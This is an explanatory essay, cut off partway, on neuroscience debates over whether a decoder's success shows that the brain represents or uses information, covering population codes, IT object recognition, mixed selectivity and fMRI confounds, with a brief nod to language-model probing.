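# Decodable Versus Used: Neuroscience Debates on Population Codes and Their Lessons for Language Models

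## What population codes and decoders are

A population code carries information in the joint activity of many neurons rather than in any single one. Such codes are common in the nervous system. Each "place cell" in a rat's hippocampus, for example, fires when the rat crosses one small patch of floor, and because the patches overlap, a large group of cells is active at every spot. Populations in the visual cortex similarly carry the orientation, colour and movement of things in view. To find out what a population carries, neuroscientists record its activity and fit a decoder, a statistical model that uses the activity to predict something about the world or what the animal will do. Decoders often succeed, but neuroscientists and philosophers have long disputed whether that success shows that the brain represents or uses the decoded information. Researchers who fit the same kind of model to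 the internal activity of language models face the same dispute.

### Tuning, noise and the need for many cells

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes, and the usual measure of a neuron's response is the number of spikes it fires per second over a few hundred milliseconds. Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2000), in *Information processing with population codes*, set out the standard model with cells in area MT, a region of the monkey's visual cortex whose cells respond to movement. Each cell fires fastest for one direction of motion, its preferred direction, and more slowly as the motion turns away from it. A plot of the cell's average response against direction is its tuning curve. On a single presentation, the response of cell *i* to direction *s* is

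*rᵢ* = *fᵢ*(*s*) + *nᵢ*

where *fᵢ*(*s*) is the tuning curve, often bell-shaped, and *nᵢ* is noise that changes from one presentation to the next. "Noise" here covers whatever the experimenter cannot trace to the stimulus, from chance events inside the cell to conditions that nobody controlled.

A cell that averages 20 spikes per second for motion at 90° may fire at 18 on one presentation and at 22 on another. If a cell fires at 54, that number alone doesn't show how much of the rate is due to the stimulus. Even without noise, one firing rate would fit two directions, because the cell's bell-shaped tuning curve has the same height on both sides of its peak. Another cell with a different preferred direction removes that ambiguity. Sixty-four cells with preferred directions spread around the circle produce a noisy hill of activity whose peak lies near the true direction, and losing one cell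 hardly moves the hill.

Pooling many cells also averages out their noise if each cell's noise is independent of the others', but in the brain it usually isn't. In a model that Averbeck, Latham and Pouget (2006) presented in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, noise correlations of at most 0.1 between cells changed the information in a pair of neurons by less than 1%, but cut the information in a population of a few thousand by a factor of almost 25. So an experimenter cannot measure the information in a population by recording neurons one at a time and adding up what each contributes.

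Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded 273 to 386 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice watching drifting stripes. On average, 18% of the cells were tuned to the direction of drift, 48% were tuned only to the orientation of the stripes, and 34% had no appreciable tuning. The researchers kept the untuned cells in the analysis because a cell that shares noise with a tuned neighbour can help a decoder subtract that noise. When they shuffled the trials to break the correlations between cells, the measured information rose in every dataset. From the way information grew with the number of cells, they estimated that tens of thousands of V1's hundreds of thousands of neurons hold 95% of the information it carries about direction. Most cells carry some of this information, and much of it overlaps. A decoder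 can therefore do well on many different samples of cells, so its success on one sample is weak evidence that the animal depends on those particular cells.

What "activity" means depends on the instrument:

- **Spike recording.** Electrodes in the tissue pick up the pulses of individual neurons with a precision of about a millisecond. The number of cells is often modest: three datasets that Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) used in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* had between 46 and 164.
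- **Calcium imaging.** A microscope films cells that contain a fluorescent indicator, which brightens when calcium enters a firing neuron. The glow is slower than the spikes, so Kafashan and colleagues had to work back from it to an approximate spike count.
- **Functional MRI (fMRI).** A scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect and slow trace of neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A typical voxel is more than 2 millimetres on each side, so its value pools a very large number of neurons.

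### Fitting and testing a decoder

The simplest decoder in wide use is linear. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe one that sorts brain responses into "cat" and "dog". It multiplies each neuron's response by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold:

answer "dog" if *w₁r₁* + *w₂r₂* + … + *wₙrₙ* > *c*

If each neuron is one axis of a space, every response pattern is a point in that space, and the decoder is a flat boundary with "cat" on one side and "dog" on the other.

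The experimenter chooses the weights that work best on a set of training trials. A decoder with hundreds of weights can overfit, meaning that it fits random noise in those trials and scores well on them even if the activity carries no information about the variable. Experimenters guard against this by scoring the decoder on held-out trials, which were not used for fitting. In ten-fold cross-validation, for example, the experimenter splits the data into ten parts, fits on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test. Glaser and colleagues also warn that a researcher who tries many decoders and reports the one with the best test score has in effect fitted the test data too. Calling a variable decodable therefore means that a stated class of decoder predicts it above chance on held-out data.

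What a decoder's success shows also depends on which data the experimenter holds out for testing. Suppose an experimenter trains a decoder on responses to one photograph of a cat and one of a dog. If it correctly classifies new responses to the same two photographs, this shows only that the population responds differently to two images, which is true nearly everywhere in the visual system. To test whether the population separates the two categories, the experimenter needs responses to photographs of other cats and dogs.

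Nonlinear decoders can use curved boundaries or combine responses in more complex ways, and they often recover more information than linear decoders. Glaser and colleagues compared a linear method, the Wiener filter, with an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network. They scored each decoder by R², the share of variance in the target that the decoder accounts for.

| Recording | What the decoders predicted | Linear (Wiener filter) | Nonlinear (LSTM) |
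|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey motor cortex | Cursor velocity | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Monkey somatosensory cortex | Cursor velocity | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Rat hippocampus | Position of the rat | 0.35 | 0.62 |

The linear method missed over two-fifths of what the network recovered from the hippocampus, and a better network might recover more. A decoder's score is therefore a lower bound on the information present, as Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, so failing to decode information is poor evidence that it is absent.

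Pohl and colleagues distinguish two purposes for decoders. A decoder used to measure information should be as flexible as the data allow. One meant as a hypothesis about how the brain uses the activity should be something that neurons could plausibly compute. The second purpose is a reason to use linear decoders, because a weighted sum with a threshold is a fair first approximation of what one neuron does with its inputs. Information that such a simple readout can extract in one step is called "explicit". But *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* acknowledges that little is known about the circuits that do the reading in a real brain, and they may involve many layers of processing.

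An encoding model works in the opposite direction from a decoder, predicting activity from the stimulus. A tuning curve is a simple example. A decoder can recover the stimulus perfectly even when the stimulus accounts for only a small part of the population's activity, and an encoding model is needed to measure how small that part is. Images cause activity in the visual cortex, so an encoding model follows the causal order, while a decoder that reconstructs the image reverses it. For this reason, Kriegeskorte and Douglas do not treat such decoders as models of what the brain does, though they find them useful for detecting information.

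### What the retina already carries

The retina is the brain's only source of detailed information about a visual scene. Whatever the cortex gets from the light that reaches the eye, it gets through retinal activity, and later processing cannot add to it. A theorem called the data processing inequality makes this exact. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowledge of one reduces uncertainty about the other. If a stimulus *s* affects a later area only through the retina, then

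*I*(*s*; later area) ≤ *I*(*s*; retina).

So if activity in higher visual areas carries the information that a dog is in view, activity in the retina does too. Glaser and colleagues note that a powerful enough decoder could classify images from retinal recordings, but this would not mean that the retina's purpose is to classify images.

The format of the information changes along the visual pathway. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, picture all the response patterns that one object can evoke, as it shifts, turns or changes distance, as a surface in the space of neural responses. In the retina, the surfaces of different objects are sharply curved and tangled together, like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, and no flat boundary can separate them. At later stages the surfaces are flatter and further apart, until a weighted sum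 of the responses is enough to tell the objects apart. A linear decoder can therefore do far better on a late area than on the retina without contradicting the theorem, because its score depends on the format of the information as well as the amount.

The inequality holds only where one stage is the sole route to the next. Cortical areas connect through shortcuts and loops, so an area may well carry information that a supposedly earlier one lacks. But visual information has no route around the retina, so it is rather unsurprising to find merely that some visual area "contains information about" a visible property.

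### Four claims that a decoding result may seem to support

Suppose an experimenter decodes the direction of motion from a monkey's cortex. Reports of such a result can slide between four claims:

1. The activity carries information about direction.
2. The information is in a simple format.
3. Other neurons read it out.
4. The monkey's behaviour depends on it.

Held-out decoding by any method supports the claim that the information is present. Success with a linear decoder also supports the claim about format, but only partly if the score is modestly above chance, because most of the information is then unaccounted for. Neither result establishes readout, which is a causal claim. Pohl and colleagues describe how information can be decodable without being read out. Activity may spill over from an area that the brain uses for a task into a neighbouring area that has no role in it. Activity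 in the neighbouring area then predicts both the stimulus and the animal's choice, although nothing downstream depends on it. Even when information is read out, it may not affect the behaviour under study. For example, neurons that steady the eyes might use the direction signal while the monkey is rewarded for reporting colour.

The four do not each presuppose the one before. Retinal activity does not carry object identity in a simple format, yet the brain reads out that activity, and all visual behaviour depends on it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the inference from decodability to representation the decoder's dictum. This inference must somehow get from the presence of information to its readout, and the retina suggests that readout does not require a simple format.

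### One population and three readers

A population of two neurons is enough to put numbers on that gap. Let stimulus A evoke average responses of 5 and 5, and stimulus B averages of 7 and 6, so that the means differ by (2, 1). The noise in each neuron is independent, follows a bell curve and has a variance of 1, and the two stimuli are equally likely. A reader with weights (*w₁*, *w₂*) forms the sum *w₁r₁* + *w₂r₂*. How well it can tell A from B depends on the distance between the two average sums, measured in standard deviations of the sum's noise. This quantity is called d′ ("d-prime"):

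d′ = |2*w₁* + *w₂*| / √(*w₁*² + *w₂*²)

With the threshold halfway between the averages, the proportion of correct answers is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Weights of the reader | Difference in average sum | Noise in the sum (standard deviation) | d′ | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 87% |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 2.24 | 0 | 50% |

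The weights (2, 1) are the best possible, and an experimenter with enough data would find them. Suppose a downstream cell in the animal's brain has the weights (0, 1), so it receives input from the second neuron only. It is right 69% of the time. A cell with the weights (1, −2) would perform at chance, because its average sum is −5 for both stimuli. The experimenter's decoder and the cell with weights (0, 1) can give different answers from the same activity. On a trial where the neurons respond with 7.2 and 5.1, the experimenter's sum is 19.5, which is above the threshold of 17.5, so the answer is B. The cell receives only the 5.1, which is below its threshold of 5.5, so its answer is A. The experimenter's decoder would score 87% regardless of which of these cells the brain contained.

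The fitted weights also do not show which neurons matter. If the noise of the two neurons had a correlation of 0.8, the best weights would be (2, −1), and d′ would again be 2.24. Although the second neuron fires more for B, the best decoder would count its firing as evidence for A, because it would now mainly serve to cancel noise it shares with the first. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the same warning about fMRI, where a voxel that carries only noise can receive a large weight.

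Measuring the animal's behaviour helps only somewhat. In the case with independent noise, an animal whose choices depended on the (0, 1) cell would be right 69% of the time, well below the decoder's 87%. But a cell with the weights (1, 0), which ignores the second neuron, is right 84% of the time, and a few hundred trials would not reliably distinguish an animal that depends on it from one that makes the best use of both neurons.

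## The case that linearly decodable information is available to the brain

Neuroscientists who give special weight to linear decoders argue that if a weighted sum of a population's activity is enough to tell a cat from a dog, a single neuron receiving input from that population could also tell them apart, with no further processing in between. A linear decoder's score therefore indicates how much processing the rest of the brain still has to do, which a more flexible decoder's score does not. This argument does not require any neuron to have the experimenter's weights. Its most developed form comes from research on how monkeys and people recognise objects.

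### Recognition as a problem of format

DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, argue that everyday recognition is hard because the retina's information is badly formatted, and only rarely because information is missing. About a million cells carry the retina's output to the brain, so each pattern of activity is a point in a space with about a million axes. The patterns that one face can produce form a surface in this space. The surfaces of two faces are tangled but rarely touch, so retinal activity almost always distinguishes the faces. Exceptions include heavy occlusion, where two objects can cast the same image.

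A brain could solve this problem by applying one very complicated rule to the retina's activity, or by changing the format of that activity in stages and then applying a simple rule. DiCarlo and Cox concede that the two descriptions differ largely in terminology, but they prefer the staged one because it fits the anatomy. In primates, object recognition depends on a chain of areas that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Activity takes less than 100 milliseconds to travel from V1 to IT, or about 20 milliseconds per area. DiCarlo and Cox call the change of format along this chain untangling.

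A row of four light receptors illustrates this. Each receptor responds with 1 if it is lit and 0 if it is dark. Object A is two adjacent lit spots, and object B is two lit spots with a gap between them. Each object can appear at more than one position.

| Object and position | Receptors | Pair cells | Sum of pair cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 |
| A, middle | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 |
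| A, right | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 |
| B, left | 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 |
| B, right | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 |

The five receptor patterns all differ, so the receptors carry full information about which object is present. But no weighted sum of the receptors can separate A from B. For any weights, the sums for "A, left" and "A, right" add up to *w₁* + *w₂* + *w₃* + *w₄*, and so do the sums for "B, left" and "B, right". If both A sums exceed a threshold *c*, their total exceeds 2*c*. The B sums have the same total, so at least one of them must also exceed *c*.

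Suppose we add a second stage of three "pair cells". Each adds up the activity of two neighbouring receptors and fires if the total is above 1.5, which happens only when both are lit. A sum of the pair cells with a threshold of 0.5 now picks out object A at every position. The pair cells changed the format of the information without adding any, since their only input is the receptors' activity. They even lost some, because they respond identically to B on the left and B on the right.

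The pair cells still carry the position of object A, which another reader could extract with the weights (1, 0, −1). DiCarlo and Cox put some emphasis on preserving this kind of information. Real IT neurons tolerate only limited changes in an object's position, size or angle. A population of them can flatten the objects' surfaces without collapsing them, so that one reader could extract an object's identity and another its position. In the textbook account, an ideal IT neuron responds to its preferred object regardless of such changes. A population of these ideal cells would collapse each object's surface to a point and discard everything else about the view.

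DiCarlo and Cox illustrated the idea with simulated responses to two computer-generated faces that varied in angle, position, size and lighting. The faces' surfaces were tangled in both the raw pixels and a population of 500 model V1 cells, but a flat boundary separated them in a population of 500 model IT cells. DiCarlo and Cox had given the IT cells the broad tuning that other experimenters had observed in IT, and they acknowledged that nobody knew how to compute such responses from real images. The simulation therefore shows what IT-like tuning would achieve, but recordings are needed to show whether the brain produces it.

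### What a single neuron could do

A neuron does roughly what a linear decoder does. It combines the spikes arriving from other cells, weighted by the strength of each synapse, and fires if the total is high enough. The synaptic strengths correspond to the decoder's weights, and the firing threshold corresponds to *c*. Adjusting synapses during learning corresponds to fitting the decoder. The match isn't perfect. For example, a cortical neuron generally either excites all its targets or inhibits them all, so some negative weights would require an extra cell in between.

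Rolls and Treves (2011), in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, call this operation dot product decoding, after the mathematical name for a weighted sum. They reviewed recordings from areas that deal with vision, smell, taste and memory, mainly in primates, and concluded that neurons can read the code by taking such sums. Two of their findings support this. Most of the information was in the number of spikes each neuron fired in a short time window, and synchrony between neurons, which a weighted sum of spike counts would miss, added only a little. They also found that a window as short as 20 milliseconds can be enough, about the time DiCarlo and Cox allow for each area.

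Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, likewise count information as explicit if it is "amenable to linear readout". They sketch ten ways in which the response patterns to a set of items might be arranged. In one, most items evoke distinct patterns but no simple boundary separates the two categories, so category information is present but not explicit. In another, the items form a single cloud that a flat boundary divides by category. In a third, all the items in a category evoke the same pattern. A linear decoder would succeed with both the second and third arrangements, but a later area could tell members of the same category apart only in the second, so linear decodability doesn't fully determine a population's format.

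Calling a variable available means only that, with some set of weights and some threshold, one downstream neuron could signal it if that neuron received input from these cells. The claim does not require that such a neuron exists, that its synapses have the right strengths, or that the animal's behaviour depends on it. Critics, among them Ritchie and colleagues, reply that a linear decoder is likely to find any difference between two conditions, including differences that the brain ignores. But the restriction to one step is still informative for those who study the formats themselves, because some activity fails the test, such as the raw receptor activity in the four-receptor example.

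### Reading objects from the temporal cortex

Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, tested whether linear decoders could identify objects from real IT activity. They recorded spikes at more than 300 sites in two monkeys that kept their eyes on a spot while 77 greyscale pictures of objects appeared. For most of the analysis, they pooled the spikes of the several neurons around each electrode. The pictures fell into eight predefined groups: toys, foods, human faces, monkey faces, hands and other body parts, vehicles, box outlines, and cats and dogs. The researchers trained one set of decoders to predict the group and another to predict the individual picture, using spikes from 100 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared. They tested the decoders on single presentations held out from training.

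| Recording sites | Category correct (chance 12.5%) | Identity correct (chance 1.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 49% |
| 256 | 94% | 72% |

The decoders needed very little activity. A decoder reading 256 sites got the category right 70% of the time from a single 12.5-millisecond window, 125 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The average site fired 0.18 spikes in that window, or about 46 spikes across all the sites.

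Hung and colleagues also fitted decoders to objects at one size and position and tested them on the same objects at others, because high accuracy on familiar pictures alone would not show that IT has untangled anything. Accuracy fell by less than 10%. They also fitted the category decoder to 70% of the pictures and tested it on the rest, and its accuracy was only slightly lower than before. Accuracy was substantially worse when they replaced the eight natural groups with random sets of objects, so the format of IT activity makes some groupings easier to decode than others. With more than 64 sites, more complex decoders did no better than linear ones, so a weighted sum could extract as much about the objects as any of these methods. DiCarlo and Cox add that the same linear decoders failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size.

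Hung and colleagues recorded the sites one after another and combined the recordings as if they had been made simultaneously, which removes any noise that the neurons share. Averbeck and colleagues showed that shared noise can greatly change how much information a large population carries, so the exact scores might have been different if the sites had been recorded together.

The monkeys had no recognition task, so there was no behaviour to compare with the decoders. Hung and colleagues say their results do not imply that the brain relies exclusively on IT or reads it in the same way as the decoders. The results show that downstream neurons could recognise objects quickly from a modest number of IT cells.

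### Matching the pattern of human performance

Ten years later, a group that again included DiCarlo added the missing comparison with behaviour. In *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates Accurately Predict*, Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) first measured how well people recognise objects. They made 5,760 images of 64 objects against unrelated natural backgrounds. In 64 tests that varied widely in difficulty, 104 volunteers saw images for a tenth of a second each and chose among eight possible answers. People easily told categories such as cars and animals apart, with an average d′ of 3.46. They were worse at picking out one car among eight (1.49) and close to guessing at picking out one face (0.50). They also did worse when the objects varied more in size, position and angle.

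The researchers then recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two monkeys viewed the same images. For each test, they fitted a linear decoder to the responses to some of the images and computed its d′ on others. They mainly compared the pattern of these scores with people's, to see whether the tests that were hard for people were also hard for the decoder. They measured this similarity by the rank correlation across the 64 tests, which is 1 if the order of difficulty is identical. A typical person's results had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the whole group.

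Decoders that read about 100 or more IT sites fell within the range of individual people. Decoders based on V4, raw pixels, a model of V1 and several computer-vision programs of the time all fell outside it. To check whether V4 had failed only because its cells respond to small parts of the visual field, Majaj and colleagues ran 32 tests in which the object was always at the centre. A person's typical correlation with the group was then 0.89, compared with 0.87 for IT and −0.20 for V4, although the V4 decoders were more accurate than people on 12 of the tests.

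This study is stronger evidence than that of Hung and colleagues because its comparison with people's order of difficulty could have ruled out IT, and did rule out the V4 decoders. V4 activity contains linearly decodable information about objects, in some cases more than people use. In those cases, an experimenter who measured only accuracy would have had good reason to propose V4 as the source of recognition. Accuracy also depends heavily on how many cells the experimenter records. By extrapolation, about 529 IT sites or about 22,000 V4 sites would match the median human score, if the experimenter averaged each site's response over many presentations. Adding sites raises accuracy but barely changes the order of difficulty once there are about 100 of them, so more data of the same kind cannot fix a mismatch in that order.

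Majaj and colleagues also tried decoding IT activity with finer spike timing, with the noise that neurons share from trial to trial, and with separate roles for face-selective sites and the rest. None of these improved the match with human performance, and a plain weighted sum of firing rates was sufficient. They estimated that a decoder would need about 60,000 IT neurons and about 40 training examples per object to reach human accuracy from single presentations. Some 10 million neurons send signals out of IT, so both requirements seem feasible for a brain. Feasibility matters for availability because an animal could make little use of information that required weights it could not learn.

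The match still has limits. It compares monkey neurons with human behaviour. The scores were also averages over many images, so two systems could agree on which tests are hard and still make different mistakes on individual images. The estimate of 60,000 neurons is an extrapolation, and shared noise could change it. And any area whose activity had the same format as IT's would have matched equally well, even if nothing in the brain read it. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, combined a model that links IT to behaviour with a model of how visual experience changes single IT neurons. The combined model could predict changes in how well people recognise objects. Because the link carried over to new circumstances, it is less likely to be an accident of one set of tests, but this evidence is also correlational.

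### Mixed selectivity

The argument for linear readout has also helped to make sense of neurons outside the visual system that had seemed disorderly. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) starts from the observation that single neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and following rules, respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. These mixed responses can make the code easier to read for a neuron that takes a weighted sum of them, even though they make it harder to read for an experimenter who studies the cells one at a time.

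Suppose a monkey must press a left-hand button for a cat under rule 1 and for a dog under rule 2, and a right-hand button otherwise. Neuron *p* fires (1) for the cat and stays silent (0) for the dog, while neuron *q* fires under rule 1 but not rule 2. The left-hand button is correct when (*p*, *q*) is (1, 1) or (0, 0), and the right-hand button is correct when it is (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both pairs of patterns have the same midpoint, so, as with the four receptors, no weighted sum can separate them. The animal and the rule are each perfectly decodable, but no single downstream neuron could choose the correct button from these two cells.

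A third neuron *m* that fires only for a cat under rule 1 solves the problem. The sum 2*m* − *p* − *q* is 0 when the left button is correct and −1 when the right one is, so a threshold of −0.5 separates them. Neuron *m* has *nonlinear* mixed selectivity because its response to the combination is not the sum of its responses to the picture and the rule. A cell that only added *p* and *q* would not help, because the downstream neuron can already add them.

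The advantage grows with the number of variables. Two variables with two values each give four situations, and there are 16 ways to sort these into two groups. Neurons that each respond to one variable make 14 of the 16 linearly readable, and adding *m* covers the other two. Three such variables give eight situations and 256 ways to sort them. Neurons with pure selectivity make only 104 of these linearly readable, but enough neurons with different nonlinear mixtures make all 256 linearly readable. Neuroscientists call the resulting activity high-dimensional because the average responses to the different situations spread out along many independent directions. The pair cells in the visual example work on this principle, and DiCarlo and Cox suggest that the visual cortex may too. V1 has roughly 100 times as many neurons as the retina has output cells, which gives the tangled surfaces more room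 to spread out.

The prefrontal cortex seems to rely on neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity more than some other areas do. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the two regions in monkeys performing a working memory task. These neurons were more common in the prefrontal region, where more cells became selective in the course of a trial.

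Mixing can limit generalization, though. In the extreme case, each situation has its own neuron, so any grouping is readable, but what a downstream cell learns about a cat under rule 1 doesn't carry over to a cat under rule 2. A population also has to keep related situations close enough together for learning to carry over, as IT apparently does when a decoder fitted to some pictures of vehicles works on others. An experimenter's success in decoding a particular grouping means less the more groupings the population makes readable.

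If animals benefit from a linearly readable format, one might expect the format to improve as they learn. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2026) analyzes recordings from rats that learned over eight sessions to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze. For each session, the researchers measured how often linear decoders misjudged the rat's position and velocity from activity in the prefrontal cortex or in CA1, a part of the hippocampus. The errors decreased over the sessions and accounted for about half of the variation in the rats' performance (R² of 0.51 for the prefrontal cortex and 0.48 for CA1). This would be expected if the rats used the improved format, but practised rats may also run more regular routes, which could make their position easier to decode whether or not other neurons use that information.

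## The case that decodability is a poor guide to representation

Ritchie and colleagues agree that a linear decoder, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum, resembles what a neuron computes, and that a decoder's success shows that the activity carries information. But they deny that this success is strong evidence about what the activity represents. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. By this definition, activity doesn't represent the information it carries if nothing downstream depends on that information, however well an experimenter can decode it.

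### The decoder's dictum, step by step

The decoder's dictum treats successful decoding as strong evidence of representation. Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind it as four steps and a conclusion:

1. Successful decoding shows that the activity carries information about the conditions in the experiment.
2. If a population of neurons represents something, there must be some way to decode it, or the activity would not be a code.
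3. A representation is a state that carries information about whatever reliably causes it, in a format that the rest of the system can use.
4. Linear decoders are similar enough to the brain's own readout to stand in for it.
5. So if a linear decoder succeeds, the information is probably in a usable format and the activity probably represents it.

The dictum requires an inference from decodability to representation, and only step 4 supplies it, because step 2 runs in the opposite direction. Ritchie and colleagues reject step 4. They grant that a linear decoder is biologically plausible, but argue that it can be "informationally greedy", meaning that it uses any difference between conditions that improves its score, including differences the brain ignores. An experimenter chooses a decoder's weights to separate the conditions of one experiment, whereas an animal's synaptic strengths come from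 development and learning that may have had nothing to do with those conditions.

Many neuroscientists already decline to infer representation from a nonlinear decoder's success, because a powerful enough one could extract almost anything. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders also exploit whatever signal is available. In a simulation they cite, a decoder reliably found a change in a region's overall activity that was too weak for a standard fMRI analysis to detect. A decoder's success therefore doesn't even show that the information is in the pattern across voxels rather than in their overall level of activity.

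Since the dictum is a claim about the strength of evidence, it can be written in terms of odds:

odds after decoding = odds before × *P*(success if represented) / *P*(success if not represented)

Suppose an experimenter starts with a 50% probability that an area represents some variable, and a decoder would succeed in 95% of the areas that do represent it. If the decoder would also succeed in 5% of the areas that don't, its success raises the probability to 95%. If it would succeed in 70% of the areas that don't, the probability rises only to 58%. So the dispute is largely about how often decoders succeed on information that the brain doesn't use. Nobody has a general figure for this, but the visual cortex provides some test cases, because single-cell recordings have already shown what several of its areas respond to.

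The argument is also stronger for fMRI than for spikes. A neuron could in principle implement a linear decoder of spike counts, but no neuron receives blood-oxygen levels from voxels as its input.

### Orientation in V1

In 2005, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong used fMRI to decode the orientation of striped patterns, called gratings, from V1 voxels 3 millimetres on each side. V1 certainly represents orientation, but fMRI seems too coarse to show it. Cells that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns, and a full cycle of preferences takes up about 2 millimetres of human cortex. A typical voxel is wider than that, so it pools cells with every preference, and their contributions should roughly cancel out.

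One explanation is that the columns are irregular. A voxel may happen to contain slightly more cells that prefer vertical stripes, and a decoder can combine many such small biases. Another is that preferences also vary gradually across V1, in a map coarse enough for fMRI to detect. A third is that the decoder detects the edges of the stimulus rather than the orientation of its stripes.

Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, tested the map explanation on three people. The participants watched a grating that filled a ring around their point of gaze and stepped through 16 orientations. Each voxel tended to prefer stripes that pointed towards the centre of gaze, so a voxel that responded to the area directly above the centre preferred vertical stripes, and one that responded to the area beside it preferred horizontal stripes. A linear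 decoder chose the correct orientation out of 16 in 54% of tests, compared with about 6% for guessing. The researchers then removed the part of each voxel's response that its position in this map predicted, and accuracy fell to 20%. When they removed a similar component at random, accuracy fell only to 43%. They estimated that errors in measuring the map could account for all of the remaining 20%.

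In the commentary *Are coarse-scale orientation maps really necessary for orientation decoding?*, Clifford, Mannion and colleagues (2011) questioned the claim that decoding needs this map. In *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013) used stimuli designed to cancel out the effects of such maps and concluded that decoding can work without them. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* explains why spirals are useful for this purpose. A logarithmic spiral crosses every line from its centre at the same angle. Two spirals that lean 45 degrees to opposite sides of those lines are perpendicular to each other everywhere but equally far from radial, so a preference for radial stripes can't distinguish them.

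The edge of the stimulus could produce the map even if voxels had no orientation preference of their own. An endless grating contains only one orientation. Where an aperture cuts it off, the change in contrast adds other orientations, and the mixture depends on the angle between the stripes and the edge. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, ran the gratings from the 2011 experiment through a computer model of V1. They simulated each voxel by adding up the responses of model cells with every orientation preference, which left the voxel with no built-in preference. The simulated voxels still responded more strongly to radial stripes.

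An fMRI experiment confirmed the effect in people. It used the same stripe orientations throughout but varied the contrast of the gratings either in rings around the centre or in spokes. Voxels that preferred radial stripes with the rings preferred stripes at right angles to these with the spokes. A decoder trained and tested on the same type of display was accurate, but when trained on one type and tested on the other, it performed below chance, which means it was systematically wrong. Shifting the orientation labels by 90 degrees returned its accuracy almost to the original level. The decoder had mainly learned how the stripes met the edges, which happened to predict their orientation as long as the edges stayed the same.

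Edges don't fully explain the orientation signals in V1. Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, analysed the responses of eight people who had each viewed at least 9,000 photographs. They compared a model that included orientation preferences with one that could account only for effects such as those of edges. On average, the two models explained almost the same share of the variation in V1 voxels, about 3%. But in the voxels with the clearest signals, including orientation preferences improved the predictions, and the preferences formed a radial map that edges could not explain. The researchers say their results don't settle whether decoders exploit columns or coarser patterns.

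The dictum's conclusion is true here, because V1 does represent orientation. But a decoder could have told vertical gratings from horizontal ones using the simulated voxels, which had no orientation preference. Decoding would therefore probably have succeeded even if V1 did not represent orientation, so its success is weak evidence that V1 does.

### Motion in V1 and V5/MT+

Decoders can classify motion more accurately from V1 than from an area specialised for motion. About 85% of the cells in a monkey's area MT are selective for the direction of motion, and they are arranged in columns by preferred direction. In V1 only 20–30% are selective, and there are no such columns. The human counterpart of MT, V5/MT+, is well established as a specialised motion area. In *The Coding of Color, Motion, and Their Conjunction*, Seymour, Clifford and colleagues (2009) showed volunteers red or green dots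 that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the study's decoders classified motion with 86% accuracy in V1 but only 65% in V5/MT+. Seymour and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from the difference, because the two areas may be organised differently.

*Motion Direction Biases and Decoding in Human Visual Cortex* (Wang, Merriam and colleagues, 2014) offers an explanation for several earlier results of this kind. The researchers showed people dots that drifted in one direction behind apertures of various shapes. Voxels in V1, V2 and V3 responded most strongly near the edge where the motion began. This bias depended on the shape of the aperture rather than on the direction of motion itself, and it predicted how well a decoder would perform. The researchers found no sign of this bias in V5/MT+. A decoder could therefore succeed in V1 by detecting which edge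 of the display evoked more activity.

This may not account for the 86%, though. If rotating dots fill a whole ring or disc, there is no edge where the motion begins. V1 is also larger than V5/MT+, and decoders usually do better with more voxels. Whatever the cause, an experimenter who ranked the two areas by accuracy would have picked V1 as the specialised motion area. Asking only whether decoding succeeds doesn't help much either. In *Single-Trial fMRI Decoding of 3D Motion with Stereoscopic and Perspective Cues*, Wen, Thompson and colleagues (2025) could reliably decode whether something was moving towards or away from the viewer, both from V1 and from all three motion regions they examined.

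### Difficulty and reaction time

Edges are a confound, meaning something other than the variable of interest that also differs between conditions. Participants can introduce confounds too. If one task is harder than another, people take longer over it, and many brain regions are more active while a person works on a task. A decoder may then separate the two tasks by effort alone.

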